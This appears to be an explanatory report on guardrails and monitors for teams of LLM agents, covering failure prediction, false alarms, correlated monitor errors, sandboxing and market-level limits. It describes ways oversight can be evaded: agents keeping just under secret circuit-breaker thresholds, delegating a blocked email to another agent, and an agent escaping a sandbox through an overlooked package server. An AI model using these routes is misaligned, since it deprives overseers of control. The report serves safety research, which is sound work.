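A similar failure occurred in a household run even though the guardrail initially blocked the action. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its assessment included the fact that the strip was still live. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

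In other runs, agents noticed risks without any help. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it to avoid an electric shock. A prediction is useful only if it improves on the agent's own judgement, and it can do harm if the agent relies on it instead. However, Zhao and colleagues present only seven selected cases and did not count how often agents treated a prediction as reassurance. Such reassurance is a plausible but unproven explanation for Qwen3.5-27B's lower scores with advice.

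### Accurate on average, but blind to danger

Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions without letting them affect any agent. They gave seven prediction models the beginnings of recorded runs and had them predict whether a particular action would be risky. That action was either the proposed one or a later one, up to five actions ahead on the digital tasks and up to two on the household tasks.

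For several models, recall fell sharply when they predicted beyond the proposed action, while accuracy stayed about the same. A company that chose its world model by accuracy would hardly notice the drop in recall. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 100 actions are risky. A model that recognises eight of them and raises no false alarms is right in 98 cases. If it recognises only two, it is still right in 92 cases, but its recall drops from 80% to 20%.

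The decline was not universal. Recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to predict how environments change, when it judged the later action directly. Some models did better at a later step than at an earlier one. Giving models the full rules for a task could improve recall, but having them predict the intermediate steps one at a time did not consistently help.

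The scoring was also strict. If a model predicted a leak at the fourth action and it came at the fifth, the prediction counted as one false alarm and one miss, even though the warning would have been useful to a guardrail. The recorded run is also only one of several ways the agent might have continued, so a reasonable forecast can count as wrong. The test therefore probably understates how useful the predictions are as general warnings, but it shows that the models predicted the timing of harm poorly.

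### Safety scores without much work

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a prediction matters by altering the predictions before the agent and the guardrail received them. They removed the explanation, replaced it with an unrelated sentence, damaged its key words or filled it with empty phrases. In a fifth version, they reversed the prediction, so that risky actions looked safe and vice versa. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

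| Prediction | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal, with blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Fully reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The reversed predictions gave the highest safety score, although they were wrong whenever the original ones were right. In the feedback example, a guardrail with reversed predictions would allow the email with the phone numbers. But it would also block the planner's harmless request at the start, so the team would never write the email, which would prevent the leak but leave the company without a summary. With Gemini as the agent, reversed predictions produced a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

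A safety score can therefore rise because the agents get little done. JANUS reports how often harmless tasks were completed on only one of its four benchmarks, AgentDojo, where Vanguard matched the agent without a guardrail. On the other three, including LPS-Bench, attack success rates could be low partly because the guardrail also stopped useful work. SafePred's measure of tasks completed within the rules is harder to inflate, because an agent that does nothing scores zero.

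Reduced activity does not explain everything, however. With normal predictions, Qwen3.5-27B became much safer and completed almost as much as before.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the other four alterations that safety gains can persist even when the predictions are corrupted. But those alterations changed only the explanations and left the verdict of risky or not risky in place, so the guardrail could still stop the right actions even though the agent no longer received the reason. Completion fell by about ten points, which suggests that the agent had been using the explanation to find an acceptable alternative. Results also varied by model, and for Gemini, removing, replacing or damaging the explanation lowered both safety and completion, so its content evidently mattered.

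### Testing each action in a sandbox

Zhao and colleagues replaced predictions with observed outcomes, which should have solved the problem if wrong predictions were its only cause. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked the outcome against the rules, and gave the result to the agent and the guardrail.

| Agent | Safety, predicted outcome | Safety, sandbox outcome | Completion, predicted outcome | Completion, sandbox outcome |
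|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |

Gemini's safety score rose by ten points, so better information about consequences can help considerably. This information made little difference for the other two models, and all three still committed violations.

A sandbox test shows what one action does at one moment, but a run can become unsafe through a combination of actions. In the shared-file example, saving the phone numbers would pass the test, although it makes the later leak possible. After an action passes, the agent could also wrongly assume that similar actions later in the run are safe.

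The sandbox helps only with rules its checks cover. If the checks detect personal data in emails but not access to another customer's case, an agent can pass every test and still commit a violation. The test also evaluates only the proposed action. In the feedback example, it would catch the leak at step 5, when the sender proposes the email, but it would give no reason to stop the query at step 2.

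### Do the earlier claims survive?

Zhao and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as predictors, as SafePred does, but did not run SafeMCP, Vanguard or DreamGuard. They used different benchmarks from the four earlier papers and reported no margins of error for their online results. Their study therefore doesn't refute any of the earlier results, and its results on digital tasks even support the view that a guardrail that can block actions makes agents safer.

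It does weaken the explanation that the earlier papers give for their success. A higher safety score need not come from better prediction, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that remove only the prediction. Those for JANUS and DreamGuard still stand. Both test models trained to predict risks, which may do this better than the prompted models that Zhao and colleagues used. SafePred's result on WASP is still evidence for its combination of blocking and replanning, but its claim to prevent long-term harm is based on three tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the training stage in which SafeMCP's model learns how the environment behaves, its score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, rose from 0.19 to 0.26. Removing the later reinforcement learning instead raised the score to 0.36. This suggests that learning to predict helped, but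 less than the reinforcement learning did.

A fairer comparison would run the trained guardrails on the same new tasks, with and without their predictions, and count the runs that complete the task safely.

### When other agents act in the meantime

None of the five papers measured what happens when other agents act between a prediction and the action it concerns, so what follows is inference.

A world model predicts what an action will do in the present state of the environment. In a team, that state can change while the guardrail is still checking. Suppose the sender proposes to email a file called "summary". The guardrail reads the file, finds no names and predicts no harm. Before the email goes out, the writer saves a new version with three quoted complaints, which the sender attaches. The prediction was right about the version the guardrail read, but the shops receive the new one.

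The risk grows with the number of agents and the length of the check. If 1,200 agents each act once every 30 seconds, the group takes 40 actions a second. On average, other agents take one action during DreamGuard's 25-millisecond check and about 320 during an eight-second check by a language model. Most of these would not touch the same file, but the guardrail can't rule out a conflict unless it also monitors the other agents. Sandbox tests have the same weakness, because the copy of the environment doesn't update when the original changes.

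Other agents also make the outcome of an action less certain, which creates a difficulty for SafeMCP's formal model. In that model, the guardrail should allow exactly these actions:

allowed = { *a* : Pr( next state is unsafe | current state, *a* ) = 0 }

Wang and colleagues write that every state outside the unsafe region has at least one allowed action. But they define a state as unsafe only if a catastrophe has occurred or every available action is certain to lead to one. If every action carries a 10% risk because other agents are changing the same files, the state does not count as unsafe, but the guardrail would still have to forbid every action. Their claim holds if each action has one certain outcome, which is less realistic in a busy team. In practice, an operator would have to accept some risk.

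Blocking one agent may also fail to stop the team. If the guardrail blocks the agent sending the email, the planner could give the job to another agent with an email account. A guardrail on a shared tool server, where SafeMCP runs, could in principle detect both attempts, but it would have to evaluate them against the joint trace instead of each agent's own history.

The changed file is simpler to handle. The guardrail can record which version it checked and release the email only if the attachment still matches that version. If the writer has saved a new version, the sender has to submit the email for another check.

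## What new errors do predictive monitors introduce?

When a guardrail blocks an email or a monitor stops a run, it acts before the predicted harm happens. The agents lose useful work if the forecast is wrong. A correct intervention prevents the harm, so it leaves much the same record as a false alarm. Reviewers of finished runs don't face this problem, although review is also prone to other errors, such as false alarms and shared blind spots.

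### Rare harm and false alarms

In its main test, AgentForesight raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound runs and named the right step in 59.5% of failed ones. Suppose a company uses it on 10,000 runs, of which 1% are bad. It would raise about 60 right alarms and 238 wrong ones, so only 20% of its alarms would be right. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *R* and false alarm rate *F*:

precision = *bR* / ( *bR* + (1 − *b*)*F* )

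The table applies this formula to two of the monitors that Zhang and colleagues compared.

| Monitor | Assumed base rate | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 1% | 60 | 238 | 20% |
| AgentForesight | 0.1% | 6 | 240 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1% | 54 | 4,277 | 1.2% |

The base rates are assumptions, and the calculation uses step accuracy in place of recall. AgentForesight's actual recall is 77%, counting alarms that identified the wrong step, which would give it a precision of 24% at a 1% base rate.

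The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is estimated from four alarms in 169 sound runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.65% to 6%, so the precision in the first row could be between 9% and 48%.

In the test, 125 of AgentForesight's 129 alarms (97%) were on failed runs. Precision was this high because almost half of the test runs failed. In the frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied, at least 41% of runs failed, and at that failure rate about 95% of the alarms would be correct. False alarms are therefore a minor problem for a company that only wants to save computing time on tasks its agents often fail, but a much bigger one when monitoring for rare events such as leaks and attacks.

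The same arithmetic applies to a program that reviews finished runs. Its false alarms waste reviewers' time, but they don't interrupt the agents.

### When is an interruption worth it?

At a precision of 20%, the company interrupts four sound runs for every bad one. If stopping a run always prevents the harm, this is worthwhile as long as the benefit of preventing a leak outweighs the harm of interrupting four sound runs. At a precision of 2.4%, the benefit has to outweigh the harm of more than 40 interruptions. Keeping customers' phone numbers from 400 shops might justify that many, but avoiding a badly written summary would not. A milder response needs less benefit to justify it, since a short pause for a second check is less disruptive than abandoning the run.

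Interventions can also fail or do damage. Vasudev and colleagues ran single agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that interrupted them. They counted recoveries, where a task failed without the monitor and succeeded with it, and disruptions, where the opposite happened. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor, *r* the share of those that it recovers, and *d* the share of successful tasks that it disrupts. Then:

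change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

The monitor helps if the agent's failure rate, *p*, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successful runs it disrupts. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, *r* was about 12% and *d* was about 56%. These figures give a threshold of 82% and a predicted gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 9 disruptions among 16 successful runs, so the estimate of *d* was rough, but the prediction that the monitor would help was correct. On question-answering tasks, the same agent failed only 43% of the time, and every form of intervention made its results slightly worse.

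Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success rates by at most 4 to 8 points, because the agents often handled corrections badly.

Forecasts also have to be very good if the aim is to save computing time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a coding agent with a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks it solved. They compared stopping unpromising runs with a simpler policy of choosing which tasks to attempt based on how often another model had solved them. Adding a real monitor to this policy brought no measurable benefit. Simulated monitors began to help only at an AUROC of about 0.84 with the larger of two budgets and 0.93 with the smaller. These AUROCs compare runs of the same task, and on that measure real early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The thresholds apply to saving tokens on one set of coding tasks, and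 a much weaker monitor could be worth using to prevent a serious leak.

### Calibrated forecasts

A common way to address false alarms is to calibrate the monitor so that, for example, 30% of the runs it gives a 30% risk of failure do fail. Its users can then weigh that risk against the downsides of interrupting a run.

Calibration depends on the base rate, however. Suppose that half of the runs in the calibration data failed, and the monitor gives a new run a 90% risk of failure, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of runs fail in everyday use, these odds must be divided by 99, which gives 1 to 11, or a risk of about 8%. This correction assumes that failed and successful runs each look the same in everyday use as they did in the calibration data.

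Calibrating a monitor's forecasts doesn't make its interventions safer. In experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, one model answered 64.0% of questions correctly without a monitor. When the monitor could undo the model's last action, accuracy fell to 38.0% with uncalibrated forecasts and 38.5% with calibrated ones.

An operator can instead cap the false alarm rate in advance. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose setting the alarm threshold on separate data so that at most a chosen share of sound outputs triggers an alarm, then testing the monitor with that threshold. This limits interruptions, but many alarms can still be false when failures are rare. If 1% of runs are bad and the monitor flags 1% of the good ones, only about half of its alarms will be right, even if it catches every bad run.

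### A high score without a warning

A monitor can score well and still raise its alarms too late. De Negri and colleagues studied language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they reach a length limit. They tested only single models, but this failure has a clear starting point, so they could check whether an alarm came before it.

A rule that raises an alarm only when an answer reaches the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping answer reaches that limit. But the alarm comes after the model has finished repeating itself, too late to prevent the loop.

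The problem also affected real monitors, which estimated risk from a model's internal activations. The researchers ranked 27 of them by AUROC and by the share of the text just before a loop that they flagged. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.33. When a monitor flagged a looping answer, its first alarm usually came before the loop in two of the three language models, typically by 137 to 232 tokens. In the third model, it usually came after the loop had begun.

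Some alarms precede a failure only by chance, so De Negri and colleagues also compared each monitor with random alarms set to the same false alarm rate. Six simple rules, such as counting repeated phrases, gave early warnings little or no more often than the random alarms did.

Run length can also distort a monitor's test results. Some researchers test monitors after the first 25% of a run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run has finished. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and found that its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 after a fixed number of steps that covered about as much of the run. Total run length, which no monitor can know in advance, had an AUROC of 0.61 by itself.

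Only predictive monitors make these errors. Someone reviewing a finished run can use its length and doesn't need to raise an alarm before the harm occurs.

### Failures the monitor has not met

A predictive monitor learns from failures that have already happened or that its developers have thought of. AgentForesight planted four kinds of fault in mathematics runs (a miscalculation, a premature answer, a skipped check and a misread verdict) and three in coding runs. None of these matches the shared-folder leak, in which the database reader and the sender each do their job correctly.

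New combinations of agents can also produce unfamiliar traces. If the company adds a translator to the feedback team, the monitor may miss a new kind of failure, such as the translator restoring a name that the writer removed. It may also flag sound runs because a translator's messages are new to it.

Few experiments test for both missed failures and false alarms. AgentForesight's test on unfamiliar agent frameworks had no sound runs, so it could not measure false alarms. *Dream2Discern* included sound runs in its test on new types of incident, but catching 95% of failures there would have caused false alarms on 53% of the sound runs. Its training on harder examples may help with difficult cases of known failures, but it doesn't add kinds of failure that are missing from the existing runs.

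One approach is to train a monitor only on healthy runs and have it flag anything unusual. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tests this approach on 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks. At first, the monitors detected only 28% of cases in which an agent had absorbed corrupted content. Adding a signal designed to show whether content was well grounded raised this to 59%, but the signal had no effect in frameworks where the corruption did not change the visible text.

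The published monitor worked poorly when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried it on a large set of coding runs by a different agent. Its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 over the first 30 steps and reached 0.58 to 0.60 later in the runs.

A new model can cause similar problems. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that the failures of more capable models were generally harder to predict. For runs of the same task, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are imprecise because the data averaged only about 60 pairs of failed and successful runs per model. The models also differed in ways other than capability. Still, a company that upgrades its agents should test its monitor again.

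After-the-fact review can also miss unfamiliar failures if it relies on a fixed list of failure types. But once someone reports that the shops have received phone numbers, the reviewer can work backwards from the leak, even if it is the first of its kind.

### Are there general warning signs?

A monitor would depend less on past failures if teams of agents showed the same symptoms before many kinds of failure. JEONSEWON, in *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*, tested two possible symptoms: agents sending messages in circles, and steps adding less and less new information. The developer set a target AUROC of 0.80 before looking at the results, but the actual AUROC was 0.46.

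The score had mostly measured run length, because longer runs have more chances to reach a high value. After the developer corrected for this, the AUROC fell to 0.42, and new information declined more strongly in successful runs than in failed ones. This makes sense because agents about to finish a task also stop finding new information.

This undated personal post is weak evidence against warning signs in general. The developer who wrote it was building a related product, and the labels disagreed with human judgements in about a third of the cases checked. Random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they could hide a real signal but would not reverse it. Only one of the seven frameworks recorded which agents had exchanged messages, so the developer could not properly test the idea about circles.

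*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It monitored teams of agents for loops, missing evidence and similar warning signs. In failed runs that triggered a warning, 47% to 64% of the tokens, depending on task difficulty, came after the first warning. This leaves time to act, but the figures cover only failed runs, so they don't include false alarms. A pilot in which warnings changed the agents' behaviour had only ten tasks.

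*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested warnings in debates between agents and counted them only if they came before the failure began. Its monitor classified debates up to 20 percentage points more accurately than a rule that never warns. That rule is wrong only when a debate fails, so at least 20% of the debates must have failed in the comparison with the 20-point gain. If only 1% had failed, the rule would have been 99% accurate, and the monitor could have improved on it by at most one point.

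### A forecast that prevents its own outcome

Suppose that 40% of a certain kind of run leak data if nobody intervenes, and that the company stops every run for which the monitor forecasts a leak probability above 25%. Any forecast above 25% will then be wrong, because the company will stop the run and nothing will leak. A forecast of 25% or less will also be wrong, because the run will continue and have a 40% chance of leaking.

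Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an influential economic forecast changes what people do and thereby invalidates itself. A traffic forecast can also invalidate itself if drivers avoid a road because an app predicted a jam there.

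Later scholars replied that an accurate forecast is still possible if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. In the example, the company could supervise runs more closely as their forecast risk *q* rises, so that the chance of a leak becomes 0.4 × (1 − *q*). A forecast of 28.6% is then correct, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.286) is about 0.286.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. With the 25% threshold, for example, a monitor could forecast a risk just below 25% for 62.5% of these runs and just above 25% for the rest. The company would let the first group continue, and 40% of them would leak. Those leaks would amount to 25% of all these runs, so the forecasts would be accurate on average,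 but only because the monitor's low forecasts had let most of the dangerous runs continue.

A safety monitor should forecast what would happen if nobody intervened, and the company should not count a prevented leak as a wrong forecast. The company then has to find out how the runs it stopped would have ended.

### How would the stopped runs have ended?

In the first row of the base-rate table, the company stops 298 runs. Afterwards it can find out that 40 of the 9,702 runs that continued were bad. But it has no record of whether 60 or none of the stopped runs would have leaked, so its data would look the same whether the monitor was very useful or useless.

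This also makes retraining risky. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that acting on a prediction can change the data developers later use to retrain the model, and make the model worse. As with a Markov chain re-estimated from interrupted runs, the new monitor would classify the patterns behind the 60 prevented leaks as harmless.

Agents and operators can also adapt to the monitor. Operators may rewrite tasks so that they no longer trigger alarms. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts deliberately changing an input slightly to alter the prediction as another case of performative prediction. Training agents against a monitor can make the monitor less informative.

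Reviewing a finished run doesn't erase its outcome, though any repairs that follow will change later runs.

The company can recover some of the missing outcomes by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue. It should do this only where mistakes are reversible, or in a sandbox that doesn't deliver the sender's emails. If it continues 30 of the 298 runs and six would have leaked, the estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. If staff instead choose the runs that look safest, the monitor will seem less precise than it is. If only low-risk runs are eligible, the estimate applies only to them.

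A trial before deployment can show how tasks turn out both with and without interventions. Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot that runs each of 50 tasks both ways. This is easy on a benchmark, but a company would need a realistic copy of its own systems, and the results may no longer apply once the agents change.

Random audits of runs without alarms can find failures that the monitor missed, but they must cover many runs if failures are rare. If the company audits 500 of the 9,702 runs, it will find two bad ones on average, with about a 12% chance of finding none.

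### When the monitor and the agents make the same mistake

A monitor may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. If the writer treats a customer's initials and postcode as anonymous, a monitor based on the same language model may do so too. Such errors are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve, even after adjusting for accuracy. A company that upgrades both its agents and its monitor may therefore make their errors more similar.

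Using models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The correlations are this high partly because the study measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If two models both give a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss, their errors match perfectly even though neither has a blind spot.

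In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each judged the same teammate. For the Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.5 times as often. Most of this excess came from cases that were hard for every model, which mixing different models does not fix. Mixing could remove the part specific to each model, but that part was absent for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini and was only a factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5.

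Agreement between two systems can give false reassurance. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a pair of triage agents, each wrong in slightly less than 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. The system then applied a rule that resolved disagreements cautiously. The agents had agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system still dangerously underestimated a risk. That share is high partly because the rule had already corrected many of the errors on which the agents disagreed.

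Suppose two monitors each miss 23% of bad runs. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same run in about 5% of bad runs. If they missed the same runs 3.5 times as often as chance predicts, that share would be about 19%, so adding the second monitor would reduce missed bad runs only from 23% to about 19%. The factor may be higher or lower for monitors that read agents' traces, since these experiments tested other tasks.

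Shared errors can also enter through the training data. AgentForesight is based on a Qwen model, while the agents it monitored ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which comes from a different developer. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which of those agents' runs were sound and labelled the errors in natural failures. If GPT-5.4 overlooked the same kinds of error as GPT-5.4-mini, AgentForesight would have learned to overlook them too, and the test could not have revealed this. The researchers checked the runs' final answers against reference solutions, which offers some protection.

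Review after the fact has the same weakness. METR found that when agents running on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack analysed the transcripts, they tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. But reviewers also know the outcome, which doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

Monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. A program that searches emails for phone numbers will miss a number written out in words, which a language model may notice. A language model may accept an agent's explanation for including a phone number, while the search program ignores explanations. However, if either monitor can stop a run and each has an independent false alarm rate of 2.4%, the combined rate is 4.7%. Requiring both to agree before a run stops reduces false alarms but misses more failures.

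### People who trust the monitor too much

Runs without an alarm are less likely to be bad. In the first row of the base-rate table, about 0.4% of them are bad, compared with 1% of all runs. But operators may stop checking these runs altogether. Suppose 20 of the 100 bad runs involve a new kind of leak that the monitor never flags, and reviewers used to find half of these by reading every trace. If they now read only flagged runs, they will find none of the 20, even if the company catches more leaks overall.

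Operators can also mistake a forecast of the next few steps for an assessment of the whole run, a mistake that doesn't arise once the run is finished. If a monitor forecasts three steps ahead and estimates a 2% risk, that figure doesn't cover the fourth step. An operator who assumes it does may approve an email that the agents have not yet written.

Frequent false alarms encourage the opposite mistake of dismissing real ones. At a precision of 2.4%, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right almost 98% of the time, but would let through every leak the monitor had caught. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June, when they correctly traced a network scan to a hacking test but let the test continue.

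It is unclear how common either mistake is among people who supervise agents. The tests of AgentForesight, PrefixGuard and Dream2Discern involved no human reviewers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that people may rely more on AI oversight as models' blind spots become harder to find, but its experiments measured how similar models are and did not study people's behaviour.

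A company can measure this in its own reviewers by adding traces with known leaks to their work, some with alarms and some without, and counting how many leaks they find. It can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the monitor's score. AgentForesight's alarms include the step, the agent and a short reason, so a reviewer can check a specific claim, such as "the query returned phone numbers", against the trace. Runs without an alarm give reviewers no such claim to check, so planting leaks in them is the best way to find out whether reviewers still read them.

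## How should fixed limits, forecasts and later review be combined?

Fixed limits, such as restricted accounts, isolated networks and required approvals, work as well against new kinds of failure as against familiar ones, as long as the failure requires something the company has limited.

### Limits that need no forecast

Here are five such limits for the feedback agents:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
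|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the reader's account cannot open the columns with names and phone numbers | The faulty query at step 2 | A customer has typed a phone number into the complaint itself |
| Isolation: the agents can reach only three approved servers | An upload of customer data to an outside website | One of the approved servers also stores files that outsiders can open |
| Rate cap: the sender may send 20 emails an hour | A faulty summary reaching all 400 shops before staff notice | One email goes to 400 recipients |
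| Approval: a person must release every external email | The leak at step 5, if that person notices the names | An agent saves the summary in a public folder, which nobody classed as sending |
| Automatic halt: all agents stop if an email contains a phone number | The leak at step 5, without waiting for a person | The numbers are in an attached image, which the program cannot read |

A spending cap stops agents that keep calling expensive tools in a loop, but it would help less against an agent leaking a phone number, because the leak costs almost nothing.

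The rate cap gives a slow monitor more time. If staff need 30 minutes from the first faulty email to stop the sender, a cap of 20 emails an hour limits the leak to about 10 shops. But an ordinary summary then takes 20 hours to reach all 400 shops, which is acceptable for a monthly report but not for an urgent fraud warning. The cap should count recipients across all the agents, or a second agent with an email account could send another 20 an hour.

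Every failure in the last column uses a route that nobody listed. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point in reply to people who would rather constrain agents than monitor them. They argue that relying on constraints alone means assuming someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody can predict. A company still has to know what its agents could do in order to set a fixed limit.

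OpenAI had isolated its test agents in July but overlooked the package server. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The teams' tests can reveal unlisted routes before an incident does, though a later model may find routes that the testing models missed.

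Human approval becomes harder to sustain as agents do more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act directly, such as by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. If a company had 1,200 agents that each proposed one irreversible action an hour, and each approval took two minutes, it would need 40 people approving actions at all times.

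Limits also have to hold when one agent delegates to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, lists tool authorisation and the hierarchy of delegation among the choices that contain or amplify weaknesses in multi-agent systems. For example, if the writer agent may not send email but can give the sender agent any instruction, the limit on the writer agent achieves little.

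### Limits built into markets of agents

One company can set the permissions of its own five agents, but nobody can set them for every agent when agents from many owners trade with one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose building the limits into the market. They think that artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first arise from many specialised agents working together. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this combined ability.

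They want such agents to trade inside a sandbox whose operator controls what goes in and out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had already distinguished impermeable sandboxes, which suit safe experiments, from permeable ones, which interact with the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty with permeable sandboxes the leakage problem. The market is valuable because its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is also a possible way out.

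Inside the market, each agent registers a role, such as "data analyst", which determines which tools it can call and which database tables it can query. Firewalls separate parts of the market, so an agent that runs code can call an agent with data access only through a slow, monitored gateway. For the feedback team, a gateway between the reader and the sender would add a check at the point where the shared file got through.

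Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. How large the bond must be depends on how often the overseer catches them. Suppose cheating earns an agent's owner *g*, the overseer detects it with probability *q*, and an owner who is caught loses both the gain and the bond. Cheating then stops paying if

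bond > *g*(1 − *q*) / *q*

With a gain of $1,000 and a detection rate of 20%, the bond has to exceed $4,000. If detection improves to 50%, the threshold falls to $1,000. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A bond would not have stopped the shared-file leak, because neither agent did anything wrong on its own.

Circuit breakers, borrowed from stock exchanges, automatically slow or stop trading when a measurement crosses a threshold. The trigger could be a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. The response is tiered, from limiting how often particular agents can act to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

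Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer period. They therefore want the triggers to change and to stay secret from the agents. This makes evasion harder, but honest owners also cannot tell which behaviour will get their agents halted. Agents might still work out a threshold by watching when halts occur.

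Tomašev and colleagues argue that several imperfect layers can give good protection if they tend to fail in different circumstances. Fixed limits help because a closed network connection doesn't fail in the same ways as a language model. But the framework is a proposal for a future economy, with no experiments, and they acknowledge that many of its measures still need to be developed. It also concentrates power in whoever runs the market. Anyone who took control of the system that can halt every agent could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

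### Testing the team before it starts

The company can look for missing limits before its agents handle real customers' data. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give guidance for organisations that control all their own agents. They warn that agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, and describe six ways a team of agents can fail. The examples in the table are invented.

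| Failure mode | Example in the feedback team |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure: one agent's error spreads and grows | The reader fetches the wrong month, and every later agent works with it |
| Communication failure: agents lose or misread information | The planner asks for text only, but the reader never receives that part |
| Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Neither the writer nor the checker recognises a foreign phone number |
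| Conformity bias: agents confirm one another's errors | The checker approves the draft because the writer is confident about it |
| Deficient theory of mind: an agent is wrong about what another knows or does | The writer assumes that the reader has already removed personal data |
| Mixed motives: each agent does well by its own goal, but the joint result is bad | The writer aims for vivid quotations and the checker for speed, so the names stay in |

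Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. The company could begin with simple simulations using invented customers. It would then run the team in a sandbox with a realistic database and a mail server that delivers nothing. A pilot might send summaries to five shops, with a person approving each one. Full deployment would follow, with continued monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the company should find out why before going further.

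Simulations have several weaknesses as evidence. They tend to be short, while some problems appear only after agents have adapted to one another. They often give agents fewer tools and tidier information than they will have in deployment. Rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different team, so earlier results may not apply to it. Even the pilot can mislead, because close human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less.

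Rare failures are hard to find by repeating simulations. If a leak occurs in one run in 1,000, 500 simulated runs have a 61% chance of containing none. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend provoking failures, for instance by withholding information from one agent, breaking a tool halfway through a run or adding an agent that malfunctions. Such tests can show what the agents do in these situations, but not how often the situations will arise.

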